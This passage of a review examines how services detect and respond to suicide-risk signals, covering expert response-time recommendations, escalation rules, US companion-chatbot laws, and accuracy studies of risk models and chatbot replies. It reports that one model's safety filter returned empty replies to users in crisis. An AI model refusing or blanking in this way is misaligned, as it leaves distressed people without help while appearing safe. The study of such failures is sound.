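Panel members chose the longest acceptable delay once a team learns that a participant is at imminent risk. Half chose 12 hours, 22 percent chose 6 hours, another 22 percent chose 24 hours, and one person chose 72 hours. In total, 72 percent favoured 12 hours or less, which became the recommendation. The percentages fit 18 respondents, so it passed by a single vote. The statement gives staffing as the reason for 12 hours, since a team may have nobody to watch responses between 9 pm and 9 am. It offers no evidence on how quickly a suicidal crisis develops.

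The 12 hours also start only when the team learns of the risk. The panel agreed that someone should check the data at least every weekday if the technology cannot send alerts in real time. If a participant reports a suicide plan at 6 pm on Friday and a researcher reads it at 9 am on Monday, a call at 9 pm on Monday, 75 hours after the report, would meet both recommendations.

The panel never agreed on who counts as being at low, moderate, high or imminent risk. It agreed only on asking about the desire to die, intent, a plan, and access to the method. This gap is more serious than the disagreement over time limits, because two teams can adopt the same limit and apply it to quite different people.

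Agreement was higher on the type of response. For high risk, 94 percent wanted a team member to contact the participant directly. For low and moderate risk, most thought an automated message suggesting a crisis line, a support person or a clinician was enough. The statement gives this majority as more than 61 percent in one passage but calls it a strong consensus in another, so the exact level of agreement is unclear.

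The experts split exactly in half on whether to call 911 for a welfare check. Some called it the last possible option, pointing out that police are more likely to use force against people from ethnic minorities and to kill them.

Later studies differ on how readily to contact participants. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes a protocol far stricter than the panel's. A rating of suicidal thoughts above 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, or any self-harm, triggered an automatic message to the investigators, who contacted the participant within 15 minutes. If the participant did not respond within 15 minutes, the investigators contacted the parents. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research*, however, warns that calling participants after every report of self-injury may discourage them from reporting it.

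The panel's advice does not fully apply to commercial products. Research participants go through a consent process and leave a phone number and the name of someone close to them, but many chatbot users do neither. The experts considered automated outreach sufficient for anonymous participants, and they acknowledged that they had not properly discussed platforms such as social media.

### The rules around the tiers

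Assigning a tier establishes how urgent a case is, but people can still be missed between staff, shifts and phone calls. A usable protocol needs eight more rules.

| Rule | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| A named recipient and a deputy for every shift | Everyone in a shared channel assumes a colleague has the case, or the only recipient is on leave |
| A time limit for each tier | An urgent case waits behind routine ones |
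| Stated hours of cover | An alert arrives when nobody is working |
| A minimum number of contact attempts | Staff give up after one missed call |
| A set next step when nobody answers | The case lapses after the last attempt |
| Merging of repeat alerts | One person's alerts fill the queue, or two clinicians ring the same person |
| A recorded outcome before an alert closes | Someone opens the alert, the shift ends and nobody follows up |
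| Criteria for emergency contacts and welfare checks | Staff hesitate in an emergency, or send police to someone who did not need them |

**Recipient and deputy.** Marking an alert as claimed, as Sona's clinicians do with an emoji, prevents two people from doing the same work. The protocol also needs a separate time limit for claiming alerts, because a mark does not help when nobody claims one. For example, if the named recipient has not claimed the alert after ten minutes, the deputy gets a phone call.

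Published time limits for the most urgent cases run from 15 minutes to 12 hours. Each limit needs a defined start and end point. Glasner and colleagues, for example, measure the time until a clinician begins outreach, but a team could always meet such a target without reaching anyone. It is better to set one limit for the first attempt and another for either speaking to the person or moving to the next step. The team needs enough staff to meet both, since a clinician who is busy 90 percent of the time will keep most people waiting for more than an hour.

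**Hours of cover.** A service can have staff available at all hours, or collect risk signals only when staff are present. Researchers can choose the second option because they decide when to send the questions. The study protocol *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, for example, provides for clinicians to be available throughout its survey periods. A chatbot that people can use at night cannot limit disclosures to office hours. If nobody will read an alert before morning, the automatic message should tell the user that and give contact details for a crisis line that is open at that hour.

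**Attempts and unanswered calls.** The panel strongly agreed that researchers should settle with each participant, before monitoring starts, what the team will do if calls and messages go unanswered. For high-risk adolescents, the next step should be a call to a parent. Unanswered calls are a harder problem for adult services because the tiers depend on the person's answers. Sona's protocol places welfare checks in its procedure for people who screen acute positive on the ASQ, so someone who answers neither calls nor texts, and therefore never takes the ASQ, gets only the routine follow-up, however much danger they are in. A protocol should therefore assign a provisional tier based on the original signal, so that an unreachable person who typed a plan and a time is not in the same tier as one who answered "several days" on a questionnaire.

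**Repeat alerts.** Merging repeat alerts from the same person saves work. Sona's second phase, for example, produced 284 alerts from 172 people. But some new laws treat repeated signs of risk as a reason to do more. It is probably safest to attach each new alert to the person's open case and have the responsible clinician reconsider the tier every time.

**Closing an alert.** The recorded outcome should be specific, for example "reached, safety plan made" or "not reached after four calls, emergency contact told". In Stumbo and colleagues' diagram of usual care, the workflow may end when a patient misses the questionnaire, refuses it, or denies being at risk. An unexplained blank in the record could mean any of these. Staff can properly close an alert while the person is still in danger, so managers should not read the closure rate as a measure of safety.

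**Emergency contacts and welfare checks.** Staff need written criteria because they decide under pressure, often about someone they have never met. Sona's clinicians request a welfare check only when they cannot reach the person or confirm their safety, and some experts on the panel agreed that it should be a last resort. Calling an emergency contact can also do harm, for instance if that person is the source of the distress, so a service should ask users at enrolment whom it may call. Every expert on the panel wanted participants to know in advance that their answers could lead the team to break confidentiality.

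### Standards and chatbot laws

Official texts contain few of these rules. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has a patient safety goal on suicide (15.01.01). Glasner and colleagues summarise its elements as screening, a brief severity assessment, safety planning and escalation. The goal leaves the cut-off score and response time to each organisation.

Twelve American states have passed laws on companion chatbots, AI systems that hold continuing, human-like conversations with users. All twelve require operators to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

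New York's law came first, taking effect on 5 November 2025. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol that takes "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal ideation. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, which go into a suicide prevention fund, according to the full act in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025).

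California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), which has applied since January 2026, prohibits operators from letting their chatbots engage with users unless the operators maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. That protocol must include a referral to a hotline or text line when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. The operator must publish details of the protocol and use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", a phrase the statute does not define. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

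Neither law sets a threshold or a time limit or requires human review. An operator can satisfy the referral duty with an automatic message. The table compares them with three laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The Oregon and Washington entries follow Gluck (2026), in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*.

| State | Standard for detection | Response | Public or official reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
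| New York | Reasonable efforts | Refer to crisis services | None |
| California | Evidence-based methods | Refer to crisis services | Protocol online; yearly count of referrals to the state from July 2027 |
| Washington | Reasonable methods, including for eating disorders | Automated or human referral | Protocol and yearly count online |
| Oregon | Evidence-based methods | Refer, then "additional intervention" if the user persists | Protocol and yearly public report |
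| Colorado | Evidence-based methods | Refer, then escalate repeated or severe indicators | Yearly report to the attorney general |

Oregon comes closest to requiring a full escalation protocol. Operators must use clinical best practice to decide what happens when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving the crisis line's details. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define "additional intervention", so it is unclear whether a second, firmer message would be enough.

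Colorado has tried to define such terms by regulation, in draft rules from August 2026. *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (Colorado Department of Law, 2026) defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. Its examples include item 9 of the PHQ-9, the ASQ and the Columbia scale. All of these use set questions, whereas a chatbot operator usually has software reading free conversation, so good results for the ASQ don't show how well that software works. The list of examples is open-ended, so an operator could presumably qualify by testing its own classifier to the same standard.

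Colorado's draft reporting rules are more useful than California's. A count of referrals alone is almost impossible to interpret, since a high number could mean many users in distress, a loose threshold or simply a large service. Colorado would also require the total number of conversations and the positive predictive value of referrals, which is the share that went to users who had actually expressed suicidal thoughts or a risk of self-harm. Operators would have to describe their protocols in enough detail for the state to evaluate them. The draft's examples of what to describe include the criteria for human review and any cases in which the software detects risk but nobody responds. The draft does not set a response time.

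*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce in response to a revised draft of 6 October, asks for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first obligations under them. The final wording may differ from the draft.

Current products may not meet even the minimum that all twelve laws share. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports on research in which chatbots recognised distress well but frequently failed to refer users to help.

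### Is an unanswered alert worse than none?

An organisation that monitors for signs of risk can be accused of ignoring them, because every unanswered alert leaves a timed record that it had notice. In common-law countries, private parties generally have no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who undertakes to help and does so carelessly can be liable to a person who relied on them. A user who has read that someone will be in touch may wait for the call instead of ringing a crisis line.

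Some teams have decided not to respond in real time. *SIMON*, the protocol for a four-week phone study of suicidal ideation, adopts much of the panel's advice but rejects its recommendation to act on risk as it appears. The stated reasons are that there is no agreed definition of acute risk and that participants' data upload only over Wi-Fi. Instead, the app repeatedly shows participants helpline details. This avoids promising a response the team could not deliver, but a participant who reports a suicide plan will not get a call.

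The consensus statement gives the main response to the problem of false reliance, which is to tell people plainly what the monitoring can do. All the experts agreed that participants should be told not to rely on it to keep them safe, and 95 percent wanted them to know how often anyone checks and that the technology can fail. This works better for research volunteers than for app users, who may have clicked past a disclaimer months before the crisis. The warning is more likely to work if it appears with the alert, along with an honest estimate of when someone will call.

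In states with these laws, companion chatbot operators must look for suicide risk, but they don't have to alert a person when they find it. An automated referral meets the minimum in New York and California, so a cautious legal department may see human review as a voluntary extra that creates new ways to be at fault. Neither statute covers an alert that a person received and ignored. California's law states that its duties add to those under other law, so a company that sent the hotline number could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

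The strongest argument for human review is that some people will not call the number they receive. A late call from the service may be the only contact they get, and the service can offer it without presenting itself as an emergency line. It should not promise a call within 15 minutes if its staff can only call by the next morning.

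## Accuracy tests on past records and sample conversations

Before a service builds a protocol around risk-flagging software, it should know how often the flags are right. Researchers usually measure this by running the software on existing data and comparing the results with an answer key. No clinician sees an alert during such a test, and nobody phones the patient.

Researchers check software that reads health records against what later happened to each patient. They seldom learn what happened to the person who wrote a message, so they usually check message-reading software against a clinician's rating.

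### Predicting attempts from health records

The Mental Health Research Network, a group of American health systems that pool their records for research, produced some of the most widely studied models. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* describes how Simon and colleagues built them from records of almost 20 million outpatient visits to seven health systems between 2009 and mid-2015, made by nearly 3 million patients aged 13 or over. The data included 24,133 suicide attempts and 1,240 deaths by suicide in the 90 days after a visit.

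The model uses logistic regression, which gives each fact in the record a weight, adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. A penalty on large weights reduces many weights to zero, so the model keeps only the facts that improve its predictions. These facts go back up to five years and include psychiatric and substance use diagnoses, past attempts, medication, hospital stays, age, sex and neighbourhood income. The version Kline-Simon and colleagues tested also used answers to item 9 of the PHQ-9.

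The models' C-statistics fell between 0.83 and 0.86. For a yes-or-no outcome, the C-statistic equals the AUC, which here is the chance that the model scores a random visit followed by an attempt higher than a random visit not followed by one. Random scoring would give 0.5. Many of these comparisons are easy, because the typical patient who makes no attempt has little in their record to suggest risk. The C-statistic gives clinicians little guidance on the harder task of telling flagged patients apart.

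*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* found that models using finer detail about the timing of events predicted suicide attempts no better than simpler ones. It used a later Network sample of about 15 million mental health visits and 10 million general medical visits. A suicide attempt followed 0.65 percent of the mental health visits within 90 days. The records probably limit accuracy, because they contain only what patients have told someone and that person has written down.

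Seyedsalehi and Fazel warn against calling an AUC good or poor without considering the field. The most promising models for predicting how hospital patients with COVID-19 would fare had AUCs of 0.76 to 0.79. They add that two models with similar AUCs can differ greatly in calibration. Their example is OxSATS, a calculator that Fazel helped develop, which uses 11 routine items to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. Its AUC was 0.77 in patients from outside its development sample, and its estimates matched the observed risks reasonably well. This AUC is lower than the Network's, but everyone in the OxSATS sample had harmed themselves, so they were more alike and harder to separate by risk.

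### Testing a model somewhere new

Most tests of these models use patients much like those the developers started with. Al-Juhani and colleagues found five models that predict or detect suicidal behaviour in adolescents from health records. The developers of three used cross-validation, which means dividing the patients into, say, ten groups and making predictions for each group with a model trained on the other nine. One team held back a random share of its patients for testing, and another tested its model on later visits. The AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.88, but the reviewers rated all five studies at high risk of bias because calibration data were missing and the models were tested too little on outside patients.

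Barak-Corren, Castro and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of an Electronic Health Record-Based Suicide Risk Prediction Modeling Approach*, applied one approach across five American health systems with 3.7 million patients. This is good evidence for the approach, but it doesn't show whether a finished model, with weights learned from patients elsewhere, will work for the hospital that buys it. The model's inputs may not match the hospital's records either. To run the Network model on Kaiser Permanente's records, Kline-Simon and colleagues had to drop the census information, merge categories of race and insurance, and simplify the questionnaire answers.

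*Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* compared two finished models, the Network's primary care model and one from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, with the screening already in use. For suicide attempts within 30 days, the AUC was 0.84 for the Network model, 0.69 for the Vanderbilt model and 0.71 for the existing screening. The table gives the number of people staff would have to evaluate for each one who attempted suicide within 90 days.

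| Share of attempts caught | Vanderbilt model | Network model | Existing screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 172 | 50 | 39 |
| 50% | 177 | 61 | not possible |
| 70% | 216 | 123 | not possible |
| 90% | 253 | 189 | not possible |

The existing screening had only one cut-off, where it was at least as efficient as the better model despite its much lower AUC. The Network model's advantage is that a service can lower its threshold to flag more people, whereas the existing screening identified none of the people who died by suicide. There were so few deaths that the estimates for them are nearly useless. To identify a third of the deaths in advance with the Network model, staff would have to evaluate between 133 and 4,287 people for each death identified.

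The Vanderbilt model's weak result may reflect the population, the way local staff keep records or the kind of clinic, and this test cannot separate these causes. A service can still run the model on its own past patients, check its accuracy for each large group separately, and reject the model or move the threshold if it performs much worse for one group.

### The Vanderbilt model, alone and with a questionnaire

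The Vanderbilt model's test at its home institution was more realistic than most. For *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021) ran it in real time on 77,973 patients without showing anyone the scores. A live run uses each record as it stands that day, gaps included, whereas a study of old records may benefit from diagnoses entered weeks late. The model did well in non-psychiatric settings, but its performance varied by setting, and Walsh and colleagues advise recalibrating it before using it in each new one.

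*Clinical Decision Support to Prevent Suicide* (2022), a registry entry for a later trial, gives the model's "number needed to screen" as 271 for a suicide attempt and 23 for suicidal thoughts. This is the number of people flagged for each one who went on to have the outcome, so the predictive value is about 0.4 percent for attempts and 4.3 percent for suicidal thoughts. The entry wrongly describes it as the number of people who must receive a result to prevent one outcome, but the scores can't have prevented anything because nobody saw them.

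The flags are the same in both cases, but the figures differ because suicidal thoughts are far more common than attempts. Which figure matters depends on the response to a flag. If a clinician only asks a few questions about suicidal thoughts, they would question 23 people for each one who has them, which is not a heavy burden. If the response is designed for people about to make an attempt, the relevant figure is 271.

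The Vanderbilt team tested whether answers to a short set of questions would improve on the score. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, by Drew Wilimitis, Colin Walsh and colleagues, explains why the two might complement each other. Many people hide suicidal thoughts because of stigma, so a questionnaire can miss them. Many who die by suicide have no mental health diagnosis on file, which weakens a model built on records. About 45 percent of people who die by suicide saw a primary care clinician in the month before, but only 19 percent saw a mental health specialist.

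According to Vanderbilt University Medical Center, the study covered 120,398 visits over 15 months in which the patient had both a model score and the six-question Columbia scale. Researchers checked the records 180 days later and found 514 suicide attempts, 205 of them within 30 days of a visit. Among patients ranked in the top tenth by either method alone, about 1 in 200 attempted suicide within 30 days. When the researchers combined the two methods, the rate was about 3 in 200. Each approach picks out roughly the same number of people, so the combination also caught about three times as many attempts.

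The questionnaire, which many hospitals already use, produced a large gain, but 197 of every 200 people in the top tenth still made no recorded attempt in that month. The study did not track deaths. Emergency staff routinely asked every patient the Columbia questions, but staff elsewhere asked them as needed, so part of the sample probably consists of patients someone was already worried about. None of the results depended on a clinician acting on a score, which is why the team went on to run a randomised trial. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports that trial.

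### Grading the severity of a message

Chat services have no five-year record to work from. Many use a moderation filter, software meant to catch text that breaks a platform's rules. In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) asked whether such a filter can also be used to judge how much danger a person is in. They collected 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis, and Kim, a psychiatrist, sorted them into four levels based on the Columbia scale, each with its own response.

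| Level | What the post contains | Response | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator | A passing mention, or worry about someone else | Make sure resources are available | 127 |
| Ideation | Passive thoughts of death, no plan | Talk with the person, make a safety plan, schedule follow-up | 54 |
| Behavior | Thoughts of a method, or access to one | Prompt evaluation, help to put the method out of reach | 123 |
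| Attempt | A past or imminent attempt, or a goodbye | Emergency response | 212 |

A yes-or-no flag would put nearly all of these people in one queue. Staff would then have to either treat everyone as an emergency, which takes time from those in most danger and may frighten the rest away, or give everyone the same mild reply. As the queueing example showed, putting urgent cases first helps only while few cases count as urgent. Triage therefore needs a signal that separates "I am tired of being alive" from a message with a plan and a time.

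The filter, OpenAI's moderation tool, scores text for self-harm content from 0 to 1. Krishnan and colleagues divided the scores into four bands to match the levels and compared the results with those of general language models. Each model received a prompt, written by Kim, that defined the levels and the distinctions between them.

Their main measure of agreement was quadratic-weighted kappa. It squares the distance between the software's level and the psychiatrist's, so mistaking the lowest level for the highest counts nine times as much as missing by one level. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared distance to the average that would result if the software's answers were shuffled at random among the posts. Perfect agreement scores 1 and shuffled answers score about 0.

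On the Reddit posts, the filter scored 0.57 to 0.60 and the prompted models 0.55 to 0.70, so the weakest models did no better than the filter. The gap was much wider on a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician, where the filter scored about 0.40 and the models 0.80 to 0.90. Those sentences included ordinary remarks such as "My shoes are tied."

The filter usually erred by rating people too high. On Reddit, one version of it put 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts in the Attempt level. Krishnan and colleagues attribute its poor results on the short sentences to the same over-escalation of lower-risk statements, but it must also have missed many high-risk ones. The set has 135 sentences in the top two levels, and the filter's published accuracy and high-risk scores are compatible only if it placed at most about 75 of them in those levels. It therefore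 missed at least about 60 sentences about a method, a plan or an attempt, which is a worse fault in a triage tool than rating people too high.

The cut-offs may explain some of this. Krishnan and colleagues chose them by eye from the Reddit scores and acknowledge that a more careful method might improve the filter's results. The comparison also favours the prompted models, because Kim devised the levels, rated all the Reddit posts and wrote the prompt. Two other psychiatrists agreed closely with his ratings, but that check covered only 20 posts. A model with a high score came close to one clinician's ratings of individual posts, and nobody knows what happened to the people who wrote them.

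Results also depend on the style of the text. Asking one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to reason step by step lowered its agreement on the long Reddit posts from 0.70 to 0.47 but raised its accuracy on the short sentences from 72 to 77 percent. All the posts are in English and were collected in one week in May 2026, so a service whose users write differently, or whose slang has changed, should expect different results. The practical obstacles are small. Haiku graded a thousand posts for about a dollar, at half a second each, and scored higher on Reddit than larger, more expensive models. A service could have its own clinicians grade a few hundred of its messages and check the software against those grades every few months.

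### An AI agent as a second reviewer

Software could also check an alert against the person's history before a clinician decides. The most detailed test of this idea concerns physical health. In *From Days to Minutes*, Kim, Kung and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Sentinel for patients who measure their blood pressure, blood oxygen or weight at home. For each reading, a language model makes about ten lookups on average across the patient's diagnoses, medicines, past readings and clinical notes. It then assigns one of four levels: emergency (contact within an hour), urgent (within a day), monitor (review within two weeks) or no issue.

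The researchers ran Sentinel on 500 past readings from 340 patients. Six clinicians graded the readings, with three grading each one, and the researchers treated the majority grade as correct. A majority agreed on 467 readings and graded 104 of them emergency or urgent. The next table compares Sentinel with two simpler systems.

| System | Readings flagged | Of the 104 emergency or urgent readings, caught |
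|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-offs | 250 | 102 |
| Unusual for this patient | 41 | 19 |
| Sentinel | 144 | 92 |

Sentinel found 23 of the 24 emergencies. A review took about a minute and a half and cost 34 cents.

Kim and colleagues present Sentinel as the best balance of the three, and for a short-staffed team it probably is. It raised 106 fewer alerts than the fixed cut-offs but caught 10 fewer readings that needed action, so about 9 percent of the alerts it avoided would have been useful. A team that was willing to check a reading for a 5 percent chance of something urgent, and had the staff to do it, would do better with the fixed cut-offs. Suicide services may accept even lower odds when the response is a phone call, so they would need to set a second reviewer to dismiss far fewer alerts.

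The paper's boldest claim is that Sentinel detected emergencies more reliably than any of the clinicians. When Kim and colleagues judged each clinician against the other two who had graded the same reading, the clinicians together caught 24 of 40 emergencies, some of them counted more than once, and Sentinel caught 39. The clinicians worked quickly from a prepared summary, with median times of 7 to 28 seconds a reading, and knew that they were grading old data. Any two of them agreed on the exact level only about 60 percent of the time, so the majority vote is an unreliable standard for judging either the clinicians or Sentinel.

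Sentinel rated 105 readings higher than the majority did, 17 of them by two levels or more. In one, an 82-year-old woman with heart and lung disease had a blood pressure of 172/117 and a pulse of 59. The majority chose "monitor", but Sentinel chose "emergency" because the lower blood pressure figure was far above her usual level and her pulse had fallen by 52 beats per minute since the previous reading. In another, the majority saw no issue in an 87-year-old woman's weight, but she had left hospital the day before and had gained more than 11 pounds in about two days, a sign of fluid retention.

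Two physicians reviewed the 17 cases. The first chose Sentinel's level or a higher one in 7 cases, and the second did so in 11. In most of the remaining cases they chose a level between Sentinel's and the majority's. The first sided with the majority in two cases and the second in one, but after discussion they sided with it in none. This is decent evidence that there were reasons for the large escalations, but the physicians could read Sentinel's argument before they graded, which would tend to make them agree with it. The 12 emergency or urgent readings that Sentinel had rated too low did not get a similar review. All six original clinicians are co-authors affiliated with AnsibleHealth, the company that built Sentinel.

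A blood pressure reading can be compared with a normal range and the patient's own baseline, but a suicidal message has neither. An agent that reads a user's earlier chats might notice a change in a similar way, but this study cannot show that it would. The study also did not follow what happened to the patients.

### Recognising distress and sending the person to help

When someone first discloses a crisis to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply is part of the response. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 language models on 718 invented conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's side. For each conversation, they also rewrote and extended a machine-drafted list of what a good reply should do, and weighted each item. Three language models then judged the replies, and they agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians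 agreed with one another.

The median model scored 71 percent of the available weighted points, and the best scored 88 percent. Models were good at avoiding both harm and lecturing, and fairly good at recognising the crisis. They were worst at adding safety disclaimers and calming the situation. In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it left out at least one step that clinicians had specified for connecting the person with help, such as naming a particular crisis service. The strongest model did so in 15.9 percent of such conversations.

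A third of the conversations in which chatbots recognised distress counted as incomplete, but most of these still offered some help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of them and found that 94.5 percent offered some route to a person, and 77 percent named a crisis line or emergency service. The usual fault was vague or incomplete advice. If that sample is typical, about 6 in 100 of all the conversations where distress was recognised offered no route in the last reply, and about 2 in 100 offered none at all, which would still be a great many people over millions of conversations.

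The models scored about the same on conversations with people planning harm (70 percent) and people acting on it (72 percent), although urgency should change the reply. A safety filter caused one model to give an empty reply in 7.5 percent of conversations. The filter blocked 34 percent of the conversations where the user was becoming agitated, but fewer than 1 percent of those about planning suicide. A test that treated refusal as the safe outcome would have passed every one of these empty replies.

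The ranking of models is less reliable than the gap, because longer replies tend to score higher and the leading model falls to seventh place when scores are adjusted for length. Rein and colleagues also scored only the text of the reply, while a consumer app may add a banner with a crisis line. Transluce, an AI evaluation group, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and reported in August 2026 that, apart from resource banners, models were not generally safer in the consumer app than through the developer interface that most testers use. It also found that newer models connected people to human support significantly more often than older ones, so figures for any one model go out of date quickly.

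### Test conversations and live ones

High-risk messages make up a far larger share of all these message tests than of real traffic. A grader that catches 90 percent of high-risk messages and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others would be right in nine flags out of ten on a test set where a third of the messages are high-risk. If only one message in a thousand were high-risk, fewer than one in 50 of its flags would be right.

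*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to test the same product on both published test questions and real conversations. The product is Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. After running Ash on the test questions, the researchers audited 20,000 real conversations from consenting users. A language model searched the conversations for suicidal thoughts and self-injury, and psychologists read those that it flagged but Ash's own risk classifier had not.

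On the test sets, Ash's failure rates for suicide and self-harm ranged from 0.4 to 11.3 percent. In the live conversations, the psychologists found three cases of self-injury in which the user had received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. The three cases were 0.38 percent of the conversations the language model had flagged.

Stamatis and colleagues conclude that test sets are a poor guide to live safety. They may be right, but the tests and live use differed in several ways. The tests covered only the conversational model, while live users also had the classifier and its crisis banner. The highest test figure, 11.3 percent, counts direct answers to questions about suicide, including low-risk questions that should be answered, whereas a live failure meant that no crisis resources appeared. The live failure rate is also a minimum, as the researchers acknowledge, because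 nobody read the conversations that neither the classifier nor the language model had flagged. The audit also counted a conversation as handled once the resources were on the screen, whether or not the user contacted anyone.

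## How clinicians respond to alerts: usage logs and controlled trials

Hospital record systems log each alert and what the clinician did with it, so researchers can count how often clinicians act on alerts and how often they dismiss them. Most of this research concerns drug prescriptions, bedside monitors and sepsis. Only one randomised trial of alerts from a suicide risk model appears to have reported results. Its main outcome was whether clinicians decided to ask about suicide, and it was far too small to show whether the alerts prevented harm.

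### How often clinicians dismiss alerts

When a doctor orders two drugs that may interact badly, the record system shows a warning, which the doctor can accept or override. Clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of alerts in earlier research cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). Doctors at one Saudi hospital overrode 6,551 of 7,098 warnings (92 percent) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023).

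In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) examined how often prescribers were justified in overriding drug interaction alerts. They studied 36 American primary care practices whose hospitals had already removed many unimportant alerts. Prescribers still overrode 60 percent of 24,849 alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 of these overrides, eight from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, and judged 32 percent inappropriate. Some of the drug combinations could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure or disturb the heart's rhythm. The share of inappropriate overrides may be lower among prescribers who override less often, but the result shows that clinicians can dismiss important alerts even after a hospital has removed many unimportant ones.

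Ancker and colleagues looked for differences between clinicians who accept alerts and those who don't. They analysed three and a half years of logs from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year, for things like vaccines and diabetes tests, and about 1,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19 percent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

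Acceptance fell by about 30 percent for each additional reminder per visit. A clinician who accepted 20 percent of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept about 14 percent at four. Acceptance also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These figures compare different clinicians, and those who receive more reminders may differ from their colleagues in ways the logs don't record.

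Nurses respond to bedside monitors in a similar way. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and recorded 5,070 alarms. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87 percent in intensive care and 99 percent on the general ward called for no action. When an alarm sounded while the nurse was out of the room, the nurse took longer to come if the patient had set off 30 to 79 needless alarms in the previous two hours than if there had been fewer than 30, and longer still if there had been 80 or more. The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were, so some of the delay may come from other work.

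*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma, 2026) makes an unsupported claim that nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift were less vigilant and overrode more alerts than nurses who received fewer than 10. It cites Slight and colleagues, whose study covered American prescribers and made no such comparison. The claim therefore gives teams no basis for treating 10 or 20 alerts per shift as a safe limit.

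### Overload and learned distrust

These patterns have two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. Clinicians may be overloaded, with too many alerts and too little time to pick out the important ones. Or they may have learned to distrust alerts because most are wrong, and so don't take them seriously even on a quiet day. Hiring a second nurse to share the alerts would relieve the overload but not the distrust, because the proportion of false alarms would stay the same.

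The New York logs contain some evidence for both overload and distrust. Clinicians accepted fewer reminders when more appeared in a single visit, which fits overload. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled in a year made no difference, so crowding within the visit seems to matter more than a heavy caseload. When clinicians had overridden a reminder once, they overrode 88 percent of its repeats for the same patient. This fits distrust better, since a reminder the clinician has already dealt with is much like a false alarm. Clinicians may also simply have been consistent, because a good reason to decline a reminder often still applies months later.

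If distrust grows with experience, clinicians should accept a new alert readily at first and less often later. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 percent to about 35 percent over 36 weeks. In their own logs, they could follow six new reminders for at least six months. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. However, these clinicians were already receiving thousands of reminders a year and may have distrusted the new ones from the first day.

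The first study at the children's hospital cannot separate the explanations, because almost every alarm there was needless and a nurse who heard more alarms also heard more false ones. A later video study by the same lead researcher offers better evidence. AHRQ's *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017) puts the share of alarms that called for action at under 1 percent. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP), where the nurses worked, reports that they still answered the important alarms in under a minute on average, and responded fastest to lethal heart rhythms. They were also quicker if they had already responded to an alarm from the same patient. Nurses who respond this selectively are discounting the other alarms, a pattern that general exhaustion would not produce. But response also slowed a little with each hour of a shift,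 and nurses looking after a single patient were faster, so workload and tiredness seem to play a part too.

Clinicians can distrust alerts without being overloaded by them. One doctor told Newton and colleagues that the hospital's alerts were so ineffective that staff did not rely on them, "so there's no fatigue involved". A log of overrides would not distinguish this distrust from exhaustion. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, an intensive care nurse described silencing a repeated alarm without checking it when the patient had been on the unit for several days. Another recalled a colleague who missed a sudden drop in a patient's blood pressure because someone had silenced the alarm. The patient survived but did not recover well.

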